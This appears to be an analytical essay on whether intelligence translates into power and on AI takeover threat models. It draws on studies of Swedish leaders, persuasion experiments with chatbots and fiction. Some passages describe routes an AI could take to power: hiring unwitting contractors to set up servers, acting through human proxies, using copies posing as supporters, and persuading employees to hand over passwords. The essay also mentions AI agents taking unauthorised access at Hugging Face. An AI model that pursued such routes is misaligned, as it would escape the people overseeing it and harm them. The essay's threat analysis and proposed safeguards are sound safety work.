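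Adam Elkus makes a similar argument about people in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis. He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is an example. Putin planned it with a few close advisers, and his informants and officers told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans suffer from friction, while everyone the machine depends on cooperates. He points out that people already cheat machines that try to manage them, as when Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to make the companies' software raise fares. Elkus doesn't claim that friction decisively refutes the takeover scenarios.

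Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, argues that extra intelligence soon stops being useful. His title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity to pursue its goal of making paperclips. A genius has no advantage on problems as easy as multiplying five by five, and hardly any on some very hard ones. Hanania doubts that someone with an IQ of 160 would have a better plan for bringing democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 120.

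Hanania thinks world domination is a hard problem. An AI that wanted to rule the world could practise only on a model of it, whereas a chess program can practise on the actual game. The AI would have to act in the real world to find out whether its model was accurate. Societies also become complicated faster than they grow, just as doubling a party from three guests to six raises the number of pairs from 3 to 15. An AI could try to advance one step at a time, but each step would be harder than the last. An AI that could manipulate a few engineers might still be unable to control a state, and the delay would give people time to respond and rival AIs time to appear. Hanania calls himself a novice on AI and says he has little confidence in the argument.

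*Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, by the political scientist Fukuyama, is about economic growth rather than takeover. An engineer at an AI company had suggested that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay for it, unionised workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the streets dug up, and armed gangs profit from selling water. He believes a superintelligent machine might understand all of this and still be unable to overcome it.

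Cegłowski, Hanania and Fukuyama all describe limits on what intelligence can do. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, focuses more on which kind of AI people should fear. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. In his example, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government that gives him his authority, and his brain alone has little to do with it. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, and considers this a better model than a single AI that outthinks everyone.

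### Test scores of Swedish politicians and chief executives

Sweden is a good place to test the first premise, because its military used to examine nearly every man at about age 18. Conscripts took a written test of reasoning, and psychologists assessed traits such as perseverance, initiative and calm under stress. Two research teams later matched the results to records of who won office or ran a company.

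In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues studied everyone who stood for parliament or a municipal council from 1982 to 2010, but had test scores only for men born between 1951 and 1980. On the reasoning test, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man (about 10 IQ points), and members of parliament scored 0.84 above (about 13 points). The average rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Family background explains only part of politicians' higher scores, because the gap between elected politicians and their own brothers was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

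The table gives average scores for several groups in 2011, on a scale from 1 to 9 where the average man scores slightly above 5.

| Group | Reasoning | Leadership |
|---|---:|---:|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
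| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Doctors and economists scored higher on reasoning than the people who governed them. The politicians and chief executives were clearly above average, but any advantage they had over other professions was in leadership.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, found much the same among chief executives. Their data cover 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) scored higher than 83% of men on reasoning and 92% on personality, and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of running a company. Personality counted for 58%, reasoning for 31% and height for 12%. A centimetre of height helped about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

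More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median chief executive of a large company, and the traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that these executives received. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem to be necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient.

These results support a modest form of the first premise. Very intelligent men usually didn't reach the most powerful jobs, and the men who did were seldom the most intelligent. Intelligence did make a difference, though. Only 17% of the large-company chief executives scored in the top 4% of men on the reasoning test, but that is about four times the share you would expect if reasoning ability had no bearing on who got the job.

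The first premise, that most geniuses are not powerful, is also true partly because there are few powerful positions. The ratios that Adams and colleagues report imply that only about 150 men in their data ran large companies. If only the 60,000 men with the better traits had been eligible for those jobs, no more than one in 400 could have had one. Even in a world that chose its rulers entirely by intelligence, most geniuses would not be powerful if they far outnumbered the positions available.

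Science Norway's *Why aren't the smartest people becoming CEOs?* reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect many of the most capable men think the pressure of running a company isn't worth the money. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 18,000 of the men whose traits matched or exceeded those of the median large-company chief executive were pursuing careers in management, and most of them didn't reach that position.

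Neither study provides much evidence about extreme intelligence, because the highest score on the military's test covers the top 4% of men. Someone who reasons better than 24 out of 25 people would get the same score as someone like Einstein. Both studies also cover a single peaceful democracy, where voters and company boards choose who gets power, so they don't show what a very intelligent person could achieve by fraud or force.

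### What a narrow human range would hide

People who fear a takeover can reply that humans are too similar in intelligence for these data to settle the matter. In a professional basketball league, height may predict a player's success only weakly because everyone is tall, even though height matters in basketball. Statisticians call this range restriction, which means that a correlation weakens when it is measured in a group that varies little in one of the two quantities. Humanity might be such a group, since it includes no minds far below or far above our own.

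This formula gives the size of the effect:

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between intelligence and power across the full range of minds, and r' is the correlation in the restricted group. The ratio u is the spread of intelligence in the restricted group divided by its spread across the full range.

The formula treats power as the sum of a part that depends on intelligence and a part that depends on everything else, such as luck and family connections. In a group of minds of similar intelligence, the first part varies less and the second varies as much as before, so everything else accounts for a larger share of the differences in power.

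Suppose the correlation across all minds is 0.8 and the spread among humans is a fifth of the full spread, so that r = 0.8 and u = 0.2. Then

r' = 0.16 / √(0.36 + 0.0256) ≈ 0.26

Intelligence would account for 64% of the variation in power across all minds but only 7% among people, so a researcher who studied only people would report a weak relation between the two.

However, the 0.8 in this example is an assumption, and the formula doesn't show that any such relation exists. Nobody knows the right value of u either. If human intelligence had half the full spread rather than a fifth, a correlation of 0.26 among people would imply a correlation of about 0.47 across all minds. The formula also assumes that each additional unit of intelligence adds the same amount of power at every level, which Hanania denies. If the benefits level off just above the human range, an estimate based on people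 will be too high. Range restriction therefore weakens the inference from human careers to AI, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be powerful.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that people are so similar. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst. She cites rough guesses that between 400 and 2,800 points separate amateurs from a player who moves at random, so the human range is large compared with the space below it. But this comparison leaves out the space above the best human players, which is what matters for a superintelligence.

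### Apes, culture and nations

Comparing humans with other apes avoids range restriction because the comparison includes more than one species. According to Grace, introductions to AI risk often start with the claim that humanity triumphed over other species because it was more intelligent. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide how much forest chimpanzees have left. If a modest difference between brains led to such a large difference in power, a machine that surpassed us by a similar margin might leave us in the chimpanzees' position.

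Grace replies that this difference in power came from culture and numbers. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because other people made discoveries and passed them on, and because banks, markets and communications let millions of strangers work together. Someone twice as clever as Bob could only buy a somewhat larger share of what society already produces, and would not have technology twice as good.

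This objection is a strong reply to anyone who expects one slightly superhuman system to outdo humanity by itself. About a hundred thousand people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Grace points out that the project still took years after John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his brilliance, joined it. People who propose a threat model in which one system quickly invents weapons beyond those of any state are comparing the system with a single person, when they should compare it with a society.

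But culture and intelligence overlap as explanations of human power. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, but they have never developed anything like human technology. Something about human minds, perhaps language or a talent for imitation, made the difference. Intelligence may matter a great deal for power because it lets a group accumulate knowledge, even if it does little for an individual without a group.

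Software could also have the advantages of culture and numbers, since language models learn from human writing and can run as many copies. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and co-ordinating, so they might compete more successfully than a comparison of individual minds suggests. Her reply to the ape argument therefore makes a lone genius look less dangerous and many copies look more dangerous.

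Patel makes a similar point about nations, using a contrast from the economist Garett Jones. A person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. On this account, clever people benefit those around them, and societies with higher average IQs save more, co-operate better and can organise large projects such as building semiconductors. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like him.

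The correlation across countries doesn't prove that intelligence causes prosperity. Richer countries have better schools and healthier children, which also raise test scores, and researchers dispute the quality of the international data. But if Jones is right, studies of individual careers underestimate the benefits of intelligence, because they count only those that intelligent people keep. A company that ran a million capable instances could gain the kind of benefits that went to Trevithick's country instead of to him.

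Glen Weyl, a Microsoft researcher, believes that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). The announcement of his talk, Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, gives religions, corporations, markets and democracies as examples. These are evidence that organised groups can have far more power than any of their members, however clever, though none would meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, which has to far outperform every existing system.

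Grace uses corporations as evidence against the usual case for AI risk. Corporations pursue goals that often differ from the public's and can do things no individual could, but they haven't destroyed humanity. This is possibly because they consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or inform the authorities. If so, the evidence is less reassuring as companies replace their staff with AI, because an automated firm might have a corporation's power without the employees who would have objected.

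### Harm that needs nobody's consent

The second premise is about the power to govern. That power depends on people's co-operation, but many kinds of harm don't. Building Fukuyama's water system requires winning over residents, unions and the finance minister, but a hacker doesn't need their agreement to break into its computers.

In his essay, Hanania imagined an AI working its way up through Californian politics. Readers replied that killing people is easier than controlling them. Hanania accepted this and withdrew his claim that the complexity of society was a useful guide to the problem. One reader compared a takeover to driving from Los Angeles to New York. The driver doesn't need to predict what everyone else on the road will do, only to keep heading roughly north-east and avoid the nearest cars.

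Some replies go too far in the other direction. Several readers suggested that an AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus, and one called this "extremely easy", but they offered no evidence that it was. Even without needing votes, such a plan would still depend on laboratories, materials and trials that might fail. Before assuming that the difficulty of winning people over would limit an AI, an analyst should check which steps of the threat model require anyone's consent.

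Money is also easier than political office to get without legitimacy. Another reader mentioned Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who is thought to have become a billionaire. This shows that someone can become rich without appearing in public, but it is only one case, and Nakamoto was well placed at the start of a new market. Money can pay for servers and workers, but it can't guarantee that the police won't interfere with them.

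### Two meanings of intelligence

The third premise is about what kind of intelligence AI has, and the word "intelligence" is easy to misuse. Patel's essay starts with a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By the same definition, Stalin might have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

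If intelligence means success at achieving goals, it is linked to power by definition. A system that could achieve almost any goal could also gain power, unless something outside its control made that impossible. But we can't learn from the definition whether anyone can build such a system, and a model's results in mathematics aren't evidence that someone has.

If intelligence means skill at abstract reasoning, its link to power has to be shown, and Patel argues that the link is weak. Companies train AI to excel at particular economically valuable tasks, such as programming, which he thinks have little to do with what makes a politician powerful. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people, because their designers isolated strategic reasoning from everything else that determines who has power.

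People on both sides can confuse the two meanings of intelligence. Someone who fears a takeover may see that models are getting better at mathematics, call this growing intelligence, and conclude that the models are getting better at achieving any goal. A critic may note that mathematicians aren't powerful and conclude that a superintelligence wouldn't be either. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, including negotiation, organisation and political judgement, so a machine that was superhuman only at mathematics wouldn't qualify.

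The argument at the start of this section therefore doesn't establish its conclusion. At most, premises 1 to 3 show that superhuman technical ability alone wouldn't make a system powerful. They don't rule out a system that also has the other abilities that power requires.

Patel accepts that developers could build such a system, since whatever skills and drives Trump has could exist in a digital mind. A reader who replied to his essay on a forum argued that AI might combine abilities that people rarely have together, such as political skill and a knowledge of what physics makes possible. People combine these abilities by forming organisations, but an AI with the right training might have both, and thousands of copies to use them. The reader gives no evidence that anyone is close to this. Still, companies have commercial reasons to train AI in sales, negotiation and management as well as programming,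 and researchers can test those skills directly, as they already do with persuasion. The third premise describes what developers have concentrated on so far, and they could change that.

An AI's technical ability can also give power to someone else. Grace expects the income from an AI system's work will usually go to the people who own it. A company or government with a superhuman AI programmer could become much more powerful even if the AI had no ambitions of its own. A threat model that covers only the possibility of the AI taking power will miss what its owner might do with the AI.

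### Authority that people hand over

People may give an AI authority because it is useful, so legitimacy and trust may not be the obstacles that the second premise assumes. A bank that lets an AI approve loans has given it power over thousands of customers, and the AI didn't have to outwit anyone. Anthropic already lets Claude lead some of its research under human supervision.

One of Hanania's readers thought this would happen throughout the economy. Competition and the desire for profit would make companies rely on AI until they couldn't do without it, even if it weren't especially clever. By the time a dangerous system appeared, it would already be connected to "every important lever of power". Patel's automated firms could gain influence in the same way, by offering customers a better service at a lower price.

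People might also hand over power for moral reasons. Grace imagines AI systems that own nothing, can't vote and are widely distrusted, but are very persuasive speakers. There would be a constant risk that people would give them power because they claimed to be an oppressed minority.

However, whoever delegates authority can usually take it back. The bank can cancel the system's access to its accounts, a board can replace an automated manager, and a parliament can change the law. Someone whose authority depends on others' agreement is in a weaker position than someone who can ignore their objections. For example, even a very clever prime minister has to leave office after losing a vote of confidence. Grace notes that an AI's power would likewise depend on what society allows it to do, and that people may choose not to allow much.

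Whether people can take authority back from an AI in practice depends partly on how much they rely on it. Suppose a port gives an AI the job of scheduling its ships. In the first month, the former schedulers could take over again the next morning. Ten years later, most of them have retired, the port handles twice as many ships, and nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. The port still has the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so might stop deliveries for weeks. Managers may therefore tolerate behaviour that would have led them to cancel the system in its first year.

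Competition can make switching the system off even more expensive, because a port that does so may lose customers to rivals that don't. Every port might prefer that they all rely less on AI, but none wants to go first. A regulator could solve this by setting the same limits for all of them, though that is harder if the ports are in different countries.

People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can withdraw authority, and they may notice too late. If a bank's AI uses its authority to send money abroad, the bank can withdraw that authority afterward but may not get the money back. An AI may also take access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

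These problems are easier to deal with before an organisation depends on the system. The port could keep a few human schedulers in practice, run the harbour without the AI for one day every few months, and require a person to approve any new powers the AI receives. These measures cost money and may look wasteful for years, but they preserve the port's ability to withdraw the AI's authority, which the second premise assumes.

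### Which threat models the objection weakens

The objection refutes the simple claim that whoever is most intelligent will end up in charge. It is also a good reason to doubt scenarios in which a single system, with no money or allies, talks its way into control of a government without anyone misunderstanding it, cheating it or refusing. Anyone who writes such a scenario should explain how the system gets each person's co-operation and what it does when someone refuses.

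The objection is much weaker against a threat model in which an AI steals passwords, many copies do the work of an organisation, or a government uses AI against its opponents, because none of these requires the AI to become a popular leader. The objection also leaves open the possibility that people will gradually give AI so much authority that they can't easily take it back. To detect that danger, it is better to check which decisions an organisation has handed to AI and when it last made each of them without the AI's help, since personnel files and vote counts wouldn't reveal it.

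## Whether taking power would require charisma

A hacker can do damage without anyone's consent, but an AI that meant to hold on to power would need people to keep doing things for it. Popular accounts of how leaders get such help usually start with charisma. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) used the word for a quality that makes people treat someone as exceptional and follow him. He included a possible swindler among his examples, because all that matters is how the followers regard the leader. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* describes charisma as a relationship rather than a personality trait.

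People also co-operate for reasons that have little to do with charisma. Suppose an AI needs someone to drive a computer across town. One driver agrees because of the AI's charisma. She reveres it and thinks she has a duty to obey. Another has never heard of the AI, but it convinces him in a ten-minute chat that a hospital urgently needs the computer. A third agrees out of emotional attachment, because she has talked to the AI every night for a year and is afraid of losing it. A fourth does it for £80. The devoted follower might accept danger and recruit her friends, while the paid driver will expect the same payment for the next trip.

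The argument that a takeover would require charisma runs as follows:

1. An AI needs people's help to take power.
2. Leaders win help on a large scale through charisma.
3. An AI has no charisma, or would need a superhuman amount of it.

Someone who accepts all three premises will feel safe until an AI appears that is as charismatic as a great demagogue, and may overlook a system that gets help in duller ways. Someone who accepts only the first two may make the opposite mistake and imagine that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no ten words could make him kill himself. The post is inclined to agree, and points out that even a chess program far better than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces.

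### Tasks that still need human hands

An AI can copy weights, try passwords and move money between accounts without physical help from people. But today it needs people to replace failed chips, repair power stations and handle laboratory materials, so if it disabled everyone, it would soon lose its electricity.

Better robots would let an AI rely on fewer people by taking over repairs, mining and deliveries. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the timing of AI self-sufficiency depends entirely on humanoid robots. But even a few people could be enough to stop the AI. If a power grid needs ten technicians instead of a thousand, it will still fail when all ten refuse to work.

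People might also build the robots for reasons of their own. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, describes an AI that convinces everyone AI is now safe, speeds up the deployment of robots that can run civilisation, and then takes over. The engineers and factory workers in this scenario never accept the AI as their leader. They build robots because customers want them. The AI only has to persuade people not to object, which is easier than persuading them to make sacrifices.

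So the first premise currently holds for any plan that requires lasting control, but it will weaken as machines learn to maintain one another.

### Wages, contracts and routine

Weber's own account gives good reason to doubt the second premise. He observed that people obey for reasons ranging from habit to a calculation of their own advantage. Charisma was only one of his three types of legitimate authority. Under traditional authority, people obey whoever custom has put in charge, and under legal authority they obey whoever holds an office under the rules. A purely charismatic group has no salaries, careers or fixed hierarchy, and its members live mostly on gifts. Few organisations that run ports, banks or armies work this way. A warehouse worker packs orders for customers she has never met, and a tax official applies the law under a minister he may dislike.

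People already routinely follow instructions from machines. Gladden's *The Social Robot as 'Charismatic Leader'* gives the examples of traffic signals and the recorded voice that tells passengers to step away from the train doors. He thinks people obey because these machines represent other people who have power over them. An AI agent that sends a purchase order from a company's account would benefit from the same habit. The supplier will check the order and the company's credit, and has no reason to care whether the sender is charming.

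An AI with money could hire people for small, separate tasks. To set up a room of servers, for example, it might hire an agent to find the room, an electrician to wire it, a courier to deliver the machines and a technician to install them. Each would do a normal job for normal pay without knowing what the servers were for. But the landlord would ask for identification, the bank might ask where the money came from, and every contract would leave a record. A defender might therefore find the operation by checking payments and leases, but not by looking for a cult.

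*levels of superpersuasion* argues that much of what looks like persuasion between people is exchange. An employer can offer money and status, and a car salesman can at least offer a ride in a nice car, but intelligence alone doesn't let an AI offer any of these. An AI without resources is therefore weaker than a conversation with it might suggest. The paper adds that an AI could still gain a great deal of power by running a company or a government much better than people can, even without a great talent for persuasion.

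Hired helpers have drawbacks, though. Weber thought that pay and self-interest made an unstable bond between a ruler and his staff, and that rulers normally also need their staff to see them as legitimate. A courier paid £80 to deliver parcels might quit if she learned that a rogue AI was paying her. Weber did allow that a ruler could be secure enough to drop any claim to legitimacy in front of his subjects, if they were helpless and his guards shared his interests. Even then, the ruler would need some hold over the guards. An AI might solve this problem by using robots run by its own copies, provided that the copies stayed united, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not always do.

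An AI could also rely on a person's charisma. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that it might choose several human proxies and help them take over a country, as ambitious people have done without AI. A friend of the post's author objected that power works like an efficient market, and that societies notice new tricks and push back. Critics could add that even Lenin and Bonaparte had to work within limits set by others. The author finds this unconvincing, given how much power such men had. The proxy may be a bigger problem for the AI, since a president who commands an army might decide he no longer needs the AI's advice.

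The second premise is therefore false as a general rule, though it is closer to true when people have to take risks that no wage would cover, as in an uprising.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Experiments on persuasion bear on the third premise, although they measure something narrower than charisma. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, then rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The study measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final opinions and those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

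The models received one of eight instructions at random. Those told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and those told to present facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Storytelling and other psychological techniques were less effective than facts. Two of them, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's experiences, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the idea that an AI persuades by reading each person's character, as a master manipulator does in fiction.

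The number of claims a fact-checker could test mattered most, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the cause of the persuasion, since one model did not become more persuasive when the team told it to make information up.

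Persuasive skill also took few resources to add. The team trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used the reply it picked. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. A threat model that assumes only the biggest developers will have persuasive AI would leave out this possibility.

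### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2025 study compared AI systems with one another, so it could not show whether they were more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a person or an AI, without knowing which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The control was a chat about a neutral topic.

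The debaters on the human side had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
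|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. The last row compares them with the AI in the same experiment. By that measure, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. The debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

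The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI won by supplying more material than a person can type, which is an ordinary advantage of software, and it did not need more charisma than a debating champion. Participants could barely tell when the material was false, since how much they thought a partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much was inaccurate.

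In the fourth experiment, participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per participant and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results refute the claim that an AI can't be persuasive because it is a machine, but they don't show that any participant would have followed the AI. The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies answered, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. About four and a half months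 after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. A charismatic leader's influence over followers has to fade much less than that, though nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### Why private persuasion is not a movement

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

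Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (0.05). Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but got signatures mainly from people who already did. A system trying to get people to act might therefore do better to look for existing supporters than to convert opponents.

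A movement needs many people who agree, but they also have to know about one another, act at the same time and carry on when it becomes hard or dangerous. If an AI persuades a million people in a million private chats that a government should fall, each of them may still think they are alone and stay at home. The AI could introduce them to one another, but then they could compare what it had told them and might discover any contradictions, such as promises of lower taxes to some and higher spending to others.

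Copies of an AI could pose as supporters. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a set-up in which a person watches a second AI agent start out sceptical and then accept the argument, which puts pressure on the person to conform. An operator with thousands of instances could fill a discussion with such converts for much less than it would cost to hire a crowd. They would be less useful in a strike or a march, where participants can see who has turned up.

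Charismatic leaders have also depended on circumstances. *levels of superpersuasion* gives the example of Rasputin, who gained influence over the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their sick son. Others at court, whom he had not won over, murdered him. The post adds that personality cults relied on "a poster on every street corner", and an AI would need some similar way to reach people. Weber wrote that a charismatic leader is likely to lose his authority if his followers stop benefiting, so an AI that won a following by promising miracles would have to keep producing them.

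### Attachment to chatbots

Some people have become strongly attached to an AI even though it wasn't leading them. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Some of the protesters may not have been emotionally attached to GPT-4o, but preferred its writing or had built their work around it. The protests also don't show how common such attachment was among users who didn't protest.

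The GPT-4o users who protested wanted the model back, which is different from taking orders from it. Their attachment still matters to a threat model in which someone has to switch a system off, because they got a company to reverse its decision to withdraw the model without any plan on the model's part. A developer that found a dangerous fault in a popular AI companion might face the same pressure when delay would do more harm.

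Attachment and reliance could in time develop into something closer to charisma. According to *levels of superpersuasion*, many people already seem to run their lives by Claude, and the role of trusted adviser is a strong basis for persuasion. Gladden expects people to follow machines for their apparent moral superiority, their superhuman knowledge or their romantic appeal. He thinks obedience will grow out of many small acts, without anyone deciding to obey, until people discover that they are already obedient. His evidence comes largely from novels, films and the aims of robot designers, so his account is a hypothesis.

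### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Paid participants give a persuader several minutes of attention. Outside a survey, most people would close the window. The experiments also asked for small things, such as a signature or part of £1. An employee who gives up a password can lose her job, and none of these studies measured how many people would take that risk for a stranger.

In the experiments on policy, participants also heard from only one side. In an election, both parties could use the same model, and voters would hear from friends, newspapers and advertisers as well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how often people encounter a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. This favours whoever controls a large platform, whether or not their AI is the most persuasive.

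People may also grow more suspicious, but so far labels saying that an AI wrote a message have not been found to make it less persuasive. Specific warnings are more promising. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars, cites research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a well-timed warning. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a case in which a software maintainer resisted social pressure from an AI agent.

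As with repeated attempts at hacking, such resistance helps less when any target will do. If one employee in 1,000 would give a password to a persuasive stranger, an AI that approached all 5,000 people at a large company would almost certainly get at least one password. But if one employee in 50 reported the approach, the security team could expect about 100 reports. Although the company can't make every employee immune to persuasion, it can make reports easy to file, act on the first few immediately, and make sure a single password doesn't give access to anything important.

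## The cold, logical robot of fiction and the language models that arrived

An employee can report a suspicious approach only if she notices something odd about it, and many people learned from films and novels how an AI is supposed to sound. The stock robot of fiction never makes a mistake in logic or arithmetic. It takes orders literally, misses jokes and has no feelings, or none that it understands. This version of the human-genius picture keeps the genius's reasoning but removes his social skills. An analyst who pictures this robot will underestimate an AI's conversational skill and may trust its calculations too much.

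### Asimov's robots, HAL 9000 and Data

Isaac Asimov's robots must protect people first, obey orders second and preserve themselves third. In his 1942 story "Runaround", an engineer on Mercury casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Something near the pool could destroy Speedy, and his makers have strengthened the rule about self-preservation because he was expensive. He circles the pool at the distance where the two rules balance. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a researcher loses his temper and tells a robot to get lost, so it hides among 62 others that look the same.

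HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), easily beats an astronaut at chess and later kills most of the crew. In the novel, he does this because he has orders to report information accurately but also to hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts, and he wouldn't have to lie to them if they were dead. Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, has superior mental skills but struggles to understand people. In a 1988 episode he tries to learn humour by performing for a simulated audience, and is dismayed when it laughs at everything he says.

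None of these characters fits the stereotype completely. Speedy quotes Gilbert and Sullivan and seems drunk while he circles the pool. The robot that hides starts wanting to prove it is better than a human. Data is often sensitive and keeps a cat. HAL is the clearest exception, because he chats with the crew in a soft, calm voice and can interpret their emotions. When two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting him, he reads their lips.

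The television version was cruder. Robots in 1960s series such as *Lost in Space* said that something "does not compute", and in many later stories a paradox or a display of emotion makes a machine freeze or destroy itself.

### Why the figure once made sense

When Asimov and the makers of *2001* were working, a programmer wrote down each step and the computer carried it out, including any mistakes, so real computers did take instructions literally. Researchers had their best results with problems they could describe completely. In the "blocks world", for example, a program planned how to stack wooden blocks on a table. The programmer could list where every block was and add the rule that a block can't move while another is on top of it. Nobody could write a similar description for deciding whether "nice work" is praise or sarcasm.

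In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by pointing out that evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find the old skills effortless and so underestimate how complicated they are. On this account, the ability to judge other people's motives should also be hard to build into a machine, which fits the fictional robot.

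The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers have found worth working on, rather than which ones will turn out to be easy or hard.

### How language models learned manners before arithmetic

People wrote most of the text that a language model learns to predict. If a letter begins with condolences for a death, the next sentence is much more likely to offer comfort than to discuss football. The likely reply to a rude email depends on whether the person replying is angry, frightened or joking. By learning to predict such text, the model picks up tone, style and the usual course of human feelings, without anyone having to write rules for things like sarcasm.

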